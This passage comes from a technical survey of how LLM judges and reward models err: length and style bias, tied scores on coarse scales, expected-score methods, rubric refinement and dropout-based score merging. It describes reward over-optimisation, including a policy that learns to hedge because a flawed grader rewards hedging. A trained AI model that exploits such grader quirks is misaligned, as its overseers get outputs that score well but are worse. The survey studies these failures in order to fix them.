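| Mathematics | 88.7% → 77.3% | 60.6% → 58.4% | 21.4% → 35.2% |
| Requests to refuse | 99.1% → 92.8% | 98.6% → 99.4% | 96.9% → 99.8% |
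| Requests to answer | 96.3% → 52.2% | 92.2% → 75.4% | 74.9% → 89.1% |
| Overall | 87.6% → 73.6% | 70.6% → 69.1% | 42.4% → 56.6% |

The loss on easy comparisons was part of the target, but some loss was probably unavoidable. A model that prefers polish gets many easy comparisons right without noticing the error. Without that preference, it has to rely on its ability to spot errors, which the normal comparisons measure. If style stopped mattering and nothing else changed, accuracy on easy, normal and hard comparisons would be around 70%, so the easy score would fall and the hard score would rise.

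The reweighting therefore changed which outputs the model scores higher without making it better at finding errors. In chat, polish now helps and hurts about equally. Nothing changed in code, where the model could barely distinguish correct code from incorrect code even when the styles matched.

The same benchmark defined the target and measured the result, which favours the method. On RewardBench 2, a separate test, accuracy fell by 1.4 points. Estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 GPU-hours, but the finished weights also raised hard accuracy on other Gemma 2 models, by 16.0 points on a smaller one and 13.6 points on a larger one. On Llama 3.1 8B, the gain was only 2.8 points.

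### When style carries information

The worst result in the table is for requests that sound dangerous but are harmless and should be answered. The good response is a full answer and the bad one is a refusal, which is usually short. So length is a useful clue, and the reweighted model had partly unlearned it.

Wang and colleagues traced the damage to 2,112 training pairs in which annotators had rejected a refusal and preferred an answer at least twice as long. The average weight of these pairs had fallen to 0.27, compared with 0.97 for all pairs, and the labels of more than a quarter of them had been swapped. When they reset these weights to 1 and trained again, accuracy on easy comparisons of this kind fell by 13 points instead of 44. The overall gain on hard comparisons was about the same (14.6 points against 14.2).

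This is good evidence that a grader can't safely ignore length altogether. Huang and colleagues make a similar point about long-form writing, where longer responses often contain more useful information. In their benchmark, the preferred responses average 3,208 tokens and the rejected ones 2,741. But language models chose the preferred responses for most of the tasks, so the difference may partly reflect those models' bias toward longer responses.

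How much should length count? Wang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that people prefer the longer response in 56% to 63% of pairs in public preference data. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this justifies a score gap of 0.24 to 0.53 in favour of the longer response when the grader knows nothing else. If the content makes a grader 90% sure that the shorter response is better, that is a gap of 2.20 the other way, and length should hardly matter. If the grader is only 55% sure, the gap is 0.20, and it should follow length. (This treats length and content as independent evidence.)

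A weak clue can therefore decide the ranking whenever a grader has little other evidence. This may partly explain why the Gemma model chose the polished wrong solution in nearly four out of five hard mathematics comparisons, while GPT-6, which can usually work out the answer, chose it in fewer than one in 25. If so, making a grader better at checking substance will also make it less dependent on style. Trained reward models also tend to exaggerate the link between length and quality in their data, so a lack of other evidence isn't the whole explanation.

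The defence of style is also limited, because length stops being evidence of quality once a policy in training learns to add words without adding substance.

In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) try to keep the useful part of style by training a reward model on two kinds of answer pairs. For the first, they have a language model make an answer better or worse in one respect, such as accuracy, and train the reward model to prefer the better version. For the second, they attach two answers to an unrelated question and label them as a tie. Neither answer is useful there, so the reward model learns that length and formatting alone should not raise the score. This training raised average accuracy on RewardBench by up to 5.4%, and the model was also more robust than the baselines on reWordBench.

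*RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge to list the differences between two responses and mark each one as material or immaterial before choosing. Length and decorative formatting count as immaterial unless the prompt asks for them. In training, the judge is rewarded only if it picks the right winner and its list matches reference differences that a larger model wrote. The 8-billion-parameter version averaged 76.1% on RM-Bench, ahead of the other small judges in the comparison but well behind GPT-6. Under the same rule, the judge would also disregard length when comparing a full answer with a short refusal, so it has to identify from the content which response helps the user.

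## Coarse score scales and tied scores

A judge that rates responses from 1 to 10 reduces its assessment of each response to one of ten numbers. Suppose that, before printing a score for response A, it assigns a probability of 10% to a 7, 60% to an 8 and 30% to a 9. For response B, it assigns 30%, 60% and 10% to the same scores. The average score is 8.2 for A and 7.8 for B, but 8 is the most likely score for both, so the judge prints 8 for each.

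When two responses get the same score, a program that keeps the higher-scoring one has to pick at random. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) describes a common way to build training data in which a judge scores every candidate and the developer keeps the top fraction, breaking ties at random.

### Scores that crowd near the top

Many judges use only part of their scale, which makes ties more common. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, gave 12 judges 5,000 prompts, each with one response that GPT-4 had preferred and one it had rejected. Some judges scored even the rejected responses 7 to 8 out of 10 on average. The researchers explain that most responses look good when a judge has nothing to compare them with.

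They measured how often each judge agreed with GPT-4, first counting ties as wrong and then as right. The difference between the two figures is the share of ties:

| Judge | Scale | Preferred response scores higher | Tie | Rejected response scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 1–5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| | 1–10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |
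| | 1–10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |
| Average of all 12 | 1–5 | 33.8% | 53.2% | 13.0% |
| | 1–10 | 43.2% | 35.6% | 21.2% |

The longer scale removed a third of the ties, but it broke them almost at random: on average, correct rankings rose by 9.4 percentage points and wrong ones by 8.2. If a coin toss settled every tie, average accuracy would be 60.4% on the short scale and 61.0% on the long one. Llama would gain more, rising from about 71% to 75%, and InternLM would gain nothing. Some of the new distinctions were probably noise, because the judges often gave the same response different scores on different runs. Depending on the judge, between about 40% and 80% of ratings matched the judge's most common rating for that response.

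Inflation causes ties because scores can't go above the top of the scale. It would be harmless if a judge added the same amount to every score, since the order wouldn't change. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, Son, Yang and colleagues (2026) had judges rate solutions to research-level mathematics problems from 1 to 10. More than half of the model-written solutions were wrong, yet the scores from two Qwen3 judges clustered near 10, while two GPT-OSS judges used most of the scale.

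The crowded scores still helped distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones. Son and colleagues ran each judge 64 times per solution. With each tie counted as half a win, the largest Qwen3 judge scored a correct solution above a wrong one 69.5% of the time, and the larger GPT-OSS judge 71.4%.

Language models that judge search results also inflate their scores. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, asked four small models to rate the relevance of passages from 0 to 3. The models rated 45% to 67% of passages higher than human assessors had, and only 5% to 12% lower. They rarely gave an irrelevant passage the top score, but often called it somewhat relevant.

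The number of ties depends on both the scoring format and the judge. *The Format is the Filter* compared three judges across five formats and found that the format determined the number of ties. But tie rates on the same five-point scale ranged from 42.5% to 69.0% among the 12 judges that Girrbach and colleagues tested. *IdeaReward* (2026) reports that judges restricted to whole numbers often tied more than 40% to 60% of pairs of research ideas, while reward models with decimal scores tied far fewer.

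A longer scale doesn't necessarily make a judge's scores agree more closely with people's. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, allowing fractions on all three, and found that models and people agreed most closely on 0–5.

### Choosing the best of four responses

Landesberg measured how much ties hurt best-of-n selection. The study used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four responses from Llama models, and each response had a reference quality label from 0 to 1. GPT-5 scored each response on its own, on a scale of 0 to 100, and a program kept the highest-scoring response to each prompt, breaking ties at random.

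Only about 20 distinct scores were in use, and 67% of pairs tied. For 99% of prompts, at least two responses shared the top score. The reference labels also tied in 16.1% of pairs, so not every tie was a mistake. Those reference ties may have occurred because two of the four responses came from the same model with the same instructions.

*Recovery* measures how much of the possible gain from selection a judge achieves:

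recovery = (judge's picks − random picks) / (best responses − random picks)

Landesberg gives the example of four responses with qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A random pick has an average quality of 0.7425, so always picking the best response would gain 0.1575. Recovery is the share of this gain that a judge achieves when ties are broken at random. A judge that ties all four responses recovers nothing. If it rules out only the worst, its pick has an average quality of 0.763 and recovery is 13%. If it narrows the choice to the best two, the average is 0.80 and recovery is 37%.

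In the study, GPT-5's recovery was 21.0%. It picked the best response for 31.6% of prompts, compared with about 25% for random choice. Yet its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels, which many developers would consider acceptable.

The judge's correlation with the labels looks better than its picks because it combines agreement between prompts with agreement within each prompt. When a prompt is hard and all four responses are poor, a judge that gives them all low scores agrees with the labels. This *between-prompt* agreement is useful for comparing models across many prompts, but not for choosing between four responses to the same prompt. To isolate the *within-prompt* agreement, Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average score from its scores and its average label from its labels. The correlation between the resulting values was only 0.27.

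Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the labels. The overall correlation therefore splits like this:

r_overall = r_between · √(0.74 × 0.81) + r_within · √(0.26 × 0.19)

Since r_within is 0.27, the last term is 0.06. If GPT-5's scores had not distinguished better from worse responses to the same prompt, the overall correlation would still have been about 0.41.

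Easy choices can also make a judge look better than it is. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful response to each prompt, the overall correlation rose to 0.82 and recovery to 67.2%, although GPT-5 was no better at telling the original four responses apart.

On a shared sample of 500 prompts, five other judges also had higher correlations overall than within prompts. Recovery ranged from 18.6% for Llama 3.3 70B, whose within-prompt correlation was 0.23, to 69.4% for GPT-5.2, whose within-prompt correlation was 0.70. So a judge that scores responses one at a time can select well, and GPT-5's result is a poor guide to newer models. The reference labels came with the dataset and only approximate true quality, so the exact figures could change with better labels.

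### How much of the loss comes from rounding

To test whether the coarse scale explained GPT-5's poor picks, Landesberg rounded its scores to 20 fixed levels and repeated the selection on 3,741 of the prompts. The within-prompt correlation stayed at 0.267 and recovery at 20.7%, while the tie rate rose from 65.1% to 65.2%. Landesberg concludes that rounding does not fully explain the poor picks.

The conclusion is probably right, but this test is weak evidence for it. GPT-5 already used only about 20 of the 101 available scores, so rounding to 20 levels changed almost nothing. The test does show that offering GPT-5 a 101-point scale was no better than offering it 20 levels.

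A simulation gives better evidence. Landesberg kept the judge's underlying noise the same and changed only the number of score levels:

| Score levels | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Continuous | 57.6% |
| 100 | 57.3% |
| 20 | 54.9% |
| 10 | 51.1% |
| 5 | 40.8% |

Limiting scores to 20 levels reduced recovery by less than 3 points in the simulation, so the number of levels alone can't explain why GPT-5 recovered 21%. GPT-5 concentrated its scores in a few of those levels and also made ranking errors. When two responses had different labels and GPT-5 gave them different scores, it scored the better one higher only 67.6% of the time.

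Breaking most of the ties didn't help much either. On 500 prompts, Landesberg scored each response five times and averaged the scores. This cut the share of prompts with a tie for first place from 99% to 29%, but accuracy rose by only 3 points.

Rescaling the scores can't separate tied responses. Landesberg tried a standard recalibration on five judges, which raised their overall correlations by about 23% on average but left recovery almost unchanged.

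### Comparing responses directly

GPT-5 did much better when it saw two responses together. Landesberg compared the two methods on the same 7,000 pairs:

| Method | Ties | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 59.8% | 21.1% |
| Direct comparison | 3.9% | 61.2% |

These recovery figures are for choosing between two responses, which is easier than choosing among four. They also include 500 pairs in which one response was deliberately unhelpful, and GPT-5 got nearly all of those right. Among pairs that had tied when scored separately, direct comparison was 66.3% accurate when the reference labels were close and 94.1% accurate when they were far apart.

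The advantage of comparisons didn't carry over to a stricter test with four responses, in which the judge compared all six pairs. On 100 prompts, GPT-4.1 mini recovered 26.2% with separate scores and 12.3% with comparisons. GPT-5 recovered 79.8% and 68.6%, respectively, on only 40 prompts. Comparisons also used more than twice as many tokens. GPT-5's 79.8% is so far from the 21.0% in the main study that we can't tell from this small sample which method is better.

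A larger analysis of 3,741 prompts suggests the opposite, with 51.3% recovery from comparisons and 20.7% from scores. But almost none of those prompts had all six comparisons, so Landesberg treats the result as exploratory.

Huang and colleagues found a large gap between scoring and selection on long responses. In four of their benchmark's five categories, a judge has to identify one better response among four. In the fifth, mathematical reasoning, it has to identify the correct solution of two. They ran the same judges in two modes, either scoring each response separately or selecting the best from the full set:

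| Judge | All tasks, scoring | All tasks, selection | Reasoning, scoring | Reasoning, selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 53.1% | 74.6% | 62.0% | 78.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.8% | 73.6% | 64.9% | 90.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.7% | 69.2% | 55.7% | 73.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29.2% | 69.0% | 54.6% | 70.3% |
| GPT-4o | 41.1% | 60.9% | 64.0% | 73.1% |

The table exaggerates the practical advantage of selection. Huang and colleagues count a tie between the better response and any worse one as a failure, but a program that breaks a two-way tie at random would pick the better response half the time. Outside mathematics, they also kept a set of responses only if Gemini 2.5 Pro had preferred the better one in direct comparisons, which favours judges that compare responses.

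The mathematics labels depend on whether the answer is correct, so they don't have that bias. Even if all of Gemini 2.5 Flash's scoring failures in mathematics had been ties, breaking them at random would have raised its scoring accuracy only to 82.5%, below the 90.2% it reached by selection. For the other four judges, the treatment of ties could explain the whole gap between scoring and selection.

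Direct comparison doesn't always produce a usable preference. Yu and colleagues had their four small models choose between two passages, then swapped the order and asked again. The choice flipped in 24% to 45% of pairs, which they counted as ties. Even when one of the best passages was paired with an irrelevant one, nearly a third of choices flipped. When the choice stayed the same, it agreed with human assessors 85% to 93% of the time.

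These ties come from sensitivity to order, not from a coarse scale, since the models had no scale to use. *The Format is the Filter* also found this sensitivity in both of the comparative formats it tested.

### Reading scores from token probabilities

Another remedy keeps separate scoring but uses the probabilities behind the printed number. If P(k) is the judge's probability of printing score k, then

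expected score = Σ k · P(k), summed over every score on the scale

For the two responses at the start of this section, both of which received an 8, this gives

A: 7 × 0.1 + 8 × 0.6 + 9 × 0.3 = 8.2

B: 7 × 0.3 + 8 × 0.6 + 9 × 0.1 = 7.8

The tie disappears, and the judge has to run only once per response. Averaging many sampled scores would approach the same two numbers but would take more compute.

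The method also works for yes-or-no verdicts. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) divides the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". If the probability of "yes" is 95% for one answer and 55% for another, the judge would most likely print "yes" for both, but the probabilities rank the first answer higher.

In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) combined expected scores with a longer scale. They had a judge rate each response on a 100-point scale, then converted the expected score to the original five-point range. They tested the method on 10,800 pairs of responses, measuring how often the scores conflicted with the same judge's direct comparisons. Tied scores also counted as a conflict if the judge picked a winner in the direct comparison.

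With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, using probabilities and a 100-point scale instead of a five-point one reduced conflicts from 23.32% of pairs to 14.89%. Each change also helped on its own, with conflicts falling to 17.08% when only probabilities were used and 17.94% when only the scale was changed. With GPT-4o, the full method reduced conflicts from 27.95% to 22.60%.

Fewer conflicts don't necessarily mean better judgments, because breaking ties at random would also remove about half of the conflicts in which the scores tied but the comparison named a winner. Wang and colleagues tested accuracy by checking which method's scores came closer to human-verified reference scores. On the five-point scale, their method came closer than ordinary scoring in 51.8% of cases with Llama 3.1 70B and 50.3% with GPT-4o, so it was hardly more accurate.

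They also used the scores to choose training examples for two small models. On a test that compares a model's answers with a reference model's, the win rates were 3.2 and 3.7 points higher than with five-point scores. After a correction for length, the gains shrank to 1.4 and 1.7 points, which suggests that part of the improvement came from longer answers.

Girrbach and colleagues give stronger evidence that expected scores help a judge choose. They measured accuracy on ten sets of response pairs, breaking ties at random for printed scores. They also had judges score 22 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and correlated the resulting rankings with those of GPT-5 mini:

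| Judge | Pair accuracy, printed score | Pair accuracy, expected score | Ranking correlation, printed score | Ranking correlation, expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% | 80% | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Selene-1 70B | 78% | 82% | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Phi-4 14B | 74% | 80% | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3 14B | 74% | 64% | 0.40 | −0.15 |

For the first three judges, expected scores improved the choice between responses to the same prompt. They made almost no difference when Girrbach and colleagues correlated individual scores with reference ratings across many prompts (0.61 against 0.60 for Llama). A developer who checked only that correlation would have missed the benefit, just as one who checked only GPT-5's overall correlation in Landesberg's study would have missed its weak picks.

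Qwen3's probabilities were misleading, and ranking by expected score was worse than guessing. A probe trained on its internal activations raised the ranking correlation to 0.46, but the probe's training data came from the same dataset as the test prompts. With other training data, the correlation was 0.37, slightly below that of the printed scores. Prometheus, a judge with 7 billion parameters, didn't follow the instruction to print only a number, so it had no usable expected score.

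Overconfidence also limits the method. In 490 of Landesberg's direct comparisons, when GPT-5's token probabilities gave the first response an average 98% chance of being better, it was better only 61% of the time. When GPT-5 instead had to state a probability in words or numbers, and its estimates averaged 88%, the first response was better 76% of the time. Yu and colleagues found that in about three quarters of the pairs where a model's choice flipped with the order of the responses, it had given more than 95% probability to each of its contradictory choices. Adding the probabilities from both orders would leave such pairs almost tied.

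Getting the probabilities can also be difficult. A judge that reasons before scoring may write "Step 2" or "5 charts" first, so the program has to find the digit that is the score. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) describes searching for the label "Score:" and, if that fails, using the last suitable digit. One judge's interface returned only the 20 most likely tokens, so the researchers assigned a probability of 0.00001 to any score missing from the list. This is a small problem on a five-point scale, but 20 tokens can't cover a 100-point scale.

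Decimal scores cause another problem because a model may write them as several tokens. In an example from *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification* (2026), a score of 3.8 may be split into "3", "." and "8", so the probability of "3" covers everything from 3.0 to 3.9. The paper proposes having the judge choose among a few single-token scores and calculating the decimal from their probabilities. A judge that gives 20% probability to 3 and 80% to 4 prints 4, but its expected score is 3.8.

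## How fine a reward signal should be

Expected scores can separate two responses that would otherwise both get an 8, but this helps training only if the gap between 8.2 and 7.8 reflects a difference in quality. Researchers disagree about how often such small gaps reflect one. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that training depends mostly on ranking the very best outputs correctly, so graders need to make finer distinctions among them. Viswanathan and colleagues argue that reward models already make too many distinctions and that policies learn from the meaningless ones.

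### Why the top of the ranking matters most

Zhang and colleagues start from the ideal policy under a KL penalty, which strongly favours high scores when β, the weight on the penalty, is small. With β = 0.1, training increases the probability of an output that scores 1, relative to one that scores 0, by a factor of about 22,000. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 before training, outputs in the top tenth of that range make up 63% of what the trained policy writes.

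They describe the grader's errors with a function f that turns true quality into a proxy score. Theorem 1 assumes that the true quality of the starting policy's outputs is uniform on 0 to 1, so a quality of 0.95 means better than 95% of those outputs. It also assumes that the proxy scores have the same uniform distribution, so the grader can put outputs in the wrong order but can't give a whole group of them the same score. The KL divergence then depends only on β, and the average true quality of the trained policy is

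∫₀¹ f⁻¹(u) · e^(u/β) du / (β(e^(1/β) − 1))

Here f⁻¹(u) is the true quality of the outputs that score u. The formula is a weighted average in which the weight e^(u/β) rises steeply with the score, so mistakes about high-scoring outputs cost far more than mistakes about low-scoring ones. These are the averages for four graders:

| Grader | β = 0.1 | β = 0.04 | β = 0.01 | Limit as β → 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
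| Ranks everything correctly | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Reverses the bottom tenth | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Ties the top tenth | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Reverses the top tenth | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

In the limit, the policy writes only the highest-scoring outputs. A correct grader leads it to the best output, with a quality of 1.0. If the grader ties the top tenth, the policy keeps producing all of those outputs in their original proportions, and their average quality is 0.95. If it reverses the top tenth, its favourite is the worst output of that group, with a quality of 0.90. (The tie breaks the theorem's second assumption, so that row uses a more general formula from the same paper, with a score of 0.95 for every tied output.)

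The last row shows reward over-optimisation on a small scale, because true quality peaks at about 0.93 and then falls while the proxy reward keeps rising. Zhang and colleagues describe the win rate as collapsing when the grader is wrong about the top outputs. By their formula, reversing the top tenth can lower the win rate by at most a tenth, so a collapse requires errors over a much larger share of outputs. How the grader scores the top outputs matters a great deal when the penalty on drift is weak, but at β = 0.1 all four graders give nearly the same result.

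If a grader ranks the top tenth of outputs correctly but makes errors everywhere else, the calculated win rate quickly approaches the optimum as the policy moves away from its starting point. Ranking the top 40% correctly is enough to keep the win rate close to the optimum throughout.

### Rubrics that separate strong answers

Strong answers are rare among a weak policy's own outputs, so Zhang and colleagues took them from better models. Their procedure builds a rubric for each prompt:

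1. GPT-4.1 writes an initial list of yes-or-no criteria, each with a weight from 1 to 3.
2. A judge scores a pool of candidate answers with the current rubric.
3. GPT-4.1 receives the two highest-scoring answers, looks for what distinguishes them, and adds, rewrites, splits or deletes criteria accordingly.
4. The judge scores the pool again with the new rubric, and the cycle repeats.

In one example, the prompt describes a girl with recurrent pain at the inner corner of the eye, chills and double vision. Two answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro diagnose a blood clot in a large vein behind the eye, and both score 18 out of 20. The revised rubric includes a criterion for recommending urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, and only one answer does so. That answer scores 25 out of 27 under the revised rubric, and the other scores 22.

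However, the new ranking depends on four points that the winning answer may not have earned. The judge also credits that answer with explaining the eye pain and noting that other nerves may be affected, but the printed answer does neither. Without those four points it would score 21 and lose. The answers may have been shortened for print, but a rubric with more criteria also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake that decides the ranking.

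To test the rubrics, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO and compared its answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a finished model of the same size. The "good" pairs came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the "great" pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the diverse ones from 16 leading models of the time. These are the win rates:

| Training | Selected general prompts | LMArena prompts | Health | Finance |
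|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2% | 4.1% | 10.8% | 5.8% |
| Imitation of great answers | 35.9% | 29.6% | 25.8% | 26.0% |
| Initial rubric | 31.3% | 29.7% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| Refined on 1 good pair | 33.5% | 32.8% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| Refined on 1 great pair | 36.8% | 33.1% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Refined on 4 great pairs | 38.7% | 34.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% |
| Refined on 4 great, diverse pairs | 39.7% | 35.1% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

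Every refinement raised the win rate on all four sets of prompts. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and chose the winners, so part of the gain may come from policies learning to suit that particular grader. Replacing the initial rubric with the best refined one also raised scores on two benchmarks with rubrics written by experts, from 0.300 to 0.351 on HealthBench and from 0.269 to 0.302 on a finance benchmark, which suggests that some of the gain is real. In longer runs, policies trained on the initial rubric peaked early and then got worse, while those trained on the best refined rubric held their gains until late in training.

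It is less certain how much of this came from better ranking of the strongest answers. Zhang and colleagues checked how often each rubric agreed with GPT-4.1 on pairs of strong answers and pairs of weak ones. Refinement on four great pairs raised agreement from 40.3% to 49.2% on strong pairs and from 66.2% to 68.9% on weak ones. Training with the diverse rubric produced the best policies, yet that rubric agreed with GPT-4.1 on slightly fewer strong pairs (47.9%) and slightly more weak ones (69.8%) than the rubric refined on great pairs. Ties counted as wrong, so a rate below 50% doesn't mean the rubric did worse than chance.

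### Different scores for equally good answers

Viswanathan and colleagues use the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019" to show the opposite problem. The tournament has several events, so many names are equally correct. These are some of the scores from two popular reward models:

| Answer | Correct? | Skywork V1 | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novak Djokovic | Yes | −1.3 | 0.084 |
| Barbora Strýcová | Yes | −1.7 | 0.048 |
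| Hsieh Su-wei | Yes | −8.2 | 0.042 |
| Juan Sebastián Cabal | Yes | −15.4 | 0.031 |
| Robert Farah | Yes | −19.3 | 0.032 |
| Jack Sock | No | −18.8 | 0.035 |
| Martina Hingis | No | −21.9 | 0.031 |

Strýcová and Hsieh won the women's doubles together, yet Skywork scores them 6.5 points apart. Its gap between Djokovic and Farah is 18 points, which under the Bradley-Terry model means people would prefer Djokovic by odds of about 66 million to one. Some users probably expect a singles champion, but not nearly that strongly. Skywork also scores Farah, a correct answer, below Sock, a wrong one.

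Standard benchmarks mostly compare a better response with a worse one, so they reveal the error about Farah but not the arbitrary gaps between correct answers. Viswanathan and colleagues therefore measure two properties separately. Let u be true quality, r the grader's score and ε a tolerance within which two scores count as equal. *Discriminative ability* is the probability that the better of two unequal responses scores higher by more than ε:

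D(ε) = P(r(a) > r(b) + ε, given that u(a) > u(b))

*Specificity* is the probability that two equally good responses score within ε of each other:

Spec(ε) = P(|r(a) − r(b)| ≤ ε, given that u(a) = u(b))

With a tolerance of ε = 3, Skywork has a discriminative ability of 83.3% on this prompt but a specificity of 25%. A larger tolerance would raise its specificity, but more correct answers would tie with wrong ones.

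A simple model makes this trade-off exact. Suppose that true quality comes in whole steps, that each step adds s to the score, and that the grader also adds an error drawn evenly from −s/2 to s/2. The error is never large enough to put a worse response above a better one, so discriminative ability is perfect at zero tolerance. Specificity is zero, however, because two equally good responses almost never get exactly the same score. If we measure ε in units of s, then for responses one step apart

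D(ε) = 1 − ε²/2

and for equally good responses

Spec(ε) = ε(2 − ε)

The average of discriminative ability and specificity is ½ + ε − ¾ε², where ε is the tolerance. It peaks at ε = 2/3, where discriminative ability is 7/9, specificity is 8/9 and their average is 5/6. But if true quality has just two levels, a cut halfway between them gives every good response 1 and every bad response 0, so both measures are perfect.

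This comparison favours the cut because it assumes someone knows where to place it. A cut through the middle of a quality level would give different scores to half of all equally good pairs. In a more realistic version, the errors follow a bell curve, so even a well-placed cut puts some responses on the wrong side. Viswanathan and colleagues prove that the best cut still averages higher than the raw scores at every tolerance from zero to one step. For example, if a step is four times the standard deviation of the errors, the cut averages 95.5%, while the raw scores with a tolerance of half a step average 88.2%.

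### Merging scores with dropout

In practice nobody knows the quality levels, so Viswanathan and colleagues estimate groups of similar responses from the reward model itself. Their method works on all the responses to one prompt:

1. The reward model scores each response normally.
2. It scores each response four more times with *dropout*, which switches off a random 2% of the network's internal values. The spread of these scores gives a standard deviation σ for each response.
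3. For each pair of responses, the method treats both scores as uncertain, with normally distributed errors. It then calculates the probability that they differ by less than a set width Δ.
4. It merges responses into groups, and stops when any further merger would put two responses together whose probability falls below a threshold p*.
5. It ranks the groups by average score and replaces each response's score with the rank of its group.

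If the scores of two responses differ by d, the probability in the third step is

P = Φ((Δ − d) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²)) − Φ((−Δ − d) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For Skywork, Δ is 10 and p* is 0.8. Suppose that four responses score 3, 9, 20 and 24, each with σ = 2. The probability is 0.92 for the first two and 0.98 for the last two, but only 0.36 for the middle pair. The method therefore forms two groups and gives the responses rewards of 1, 1, 2 and 2. In GRPO, the raw scores would have produced advantages of −1.31, −0.60, 0.71 and 1.19, while the merged ones give −1, −1, 1 and 1.

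On the Wimbledon prompt, the same settings would group Cabal and Farah with Sock and Hingis, as long as the dropout scores don't vary much. Grouping them would remove Skywork's mistaken preference for Sock over Farah, but also its correct preference for Cabal over both wrong answers. A grader that scores some correct answers near the wrong ones can't gain specificity without losing correct preferences like these.

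Viswanathan and colleagues measured the trade-off on the Ties section of RewardBench 2, where each prompt can have several correct answers and has at least three wrong ones. They set the tolerance at a tenth of the spread of scores for each prompt. These are the results before and after merging:

| Reward model | Discriminative ability | Specificity | Average | Benchmark's own score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
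| Skywork V1 | 99.2% → 97.4% | 42.4% → 52.5% | 70.8% → 74.9% | 80.2 → 69.8 |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1% → 96.0% | 45.2% → 50.4% | 71.7% → 73.2% | 71.4 → 56.7 |
| GRM | 97.0% → 82.6% | 41.4% → 78.5% | 69.2% → 80.6% | 67.7 → 45.1 |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% → 85.4% | 35.4% → 56.0% | 64.4% → 70.7% | 49.4 → 43.7 |

Merging raised specificity and the average for all four models but lowered their scores on the benchmark's own measure. That measure depends mainly on whether every correct answer to a prompt beats every wrong one, so a single tie between a correct and a wrong answer fails the prompt. For GRM, the share of prompts that passed this test fell from 83.3% to 35.3%. The average gives equal weight to losing a real distinction and removing a false one, but the two may not matter equally in training.

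A cruder method assigned 1 to every response above the median and 0 to the rest. This cut discriminative ability to 66–68%, so the placement of the groups matters. The number of dropout samples made little difference, with 3 working about as well as 12. The width Δ seems to matter most, and the researchers chose it for each reward model using only 13 handwritten prompts.

### Training on merged scores

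The main argument for merging is that a policy can learn from a grader's arbitrary preferences. Viswanathan and colleagues tested this by building reward models with a known flaw. In 80% or 90% of the training pairs, the two responses had the same tone, but only the preferred one followed a precise instruction. In the rest, the responses were equally correct, and the label favoured the one with more hedging words such as "possibly" and "maybe".

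Policies trained on the raw scores of the 80–20 model first got better at following instructions, then began to hedge more and follow instructions less well. One answered a riddle with "a casino possibly a nightclub but likely a casino", while a policy trained on merged scores answered that it was a casino. The merged scores still rewarded a little hedging, but performance on the main task did not decline. Training on raw scores did some damage even when 10% of pairs were about hedging.

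The experiment shows that a policy can find and amplify a grader's small preference for something unrelated to quality. But the researchers knew from the design that hedging was worthless and that it affected the grader's scores less than correctness did. If the smaller preference had been for something worthwhile, such as clearer writing, merging would have suppressed that too.

They also trained Llama 3.1 8B on four real reward models, using prompts about mathematics, instructions and general chat. With three benchmarks and two strengths of KL penalty, this gave 24 comparisons. Merged scores did better by more than one standard deviation in 10 of them and were about level in 14, which Viswanathan and colleagues count as zero regressions. Their results on MATH, a set of competition problems on which the starting model scored 47.2, show how to read that count:

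| Reward model | Raw, β = 0.01 | Merged, β = 0.01 | Raw, β = 0.05 | Merged, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 48.0 | 49.6 | 51.9 | 52.6 |
| Skywork V2 | 50.1 | 47.8 | 51.6 | 33.4 |
| GRM | 39.5 | 45.9 | 48.5 | 49.0 |
| ArmoRM | 19.1 | 38.0 | 20.8 | 45.1 |

With Skywork V2 and the stronger penalty, merging the scores lowered the average by 18 points. This is treated as no clear difference because one of the three runs failed badly and the standard deviation was 28.3. Merging helped most with ArmoRM, where training on raw scores had ruined the policy, but the policy still finished below its starting point. The policy finished above 47.2 in five of the eight settings with raw scores and in four with merged scores. On this benchmark, merging mostly limited the damage from poor reward models and added little when training already worked.

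The evidence is also narrow, with one starting model, one training algorithm and three runs per setting. Merging made training about 15% slower.

### Reward variance

Merging has a cost that neither discriminative ability nor specificity measures, because a policy learns nothing from a group of responses with identical scores. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied how far apart scores need to be. They define *reward variance* as the variance of the grader's scores over the policy's own outputs to a prompt, which equals half the average squared gap between two of those outputs:

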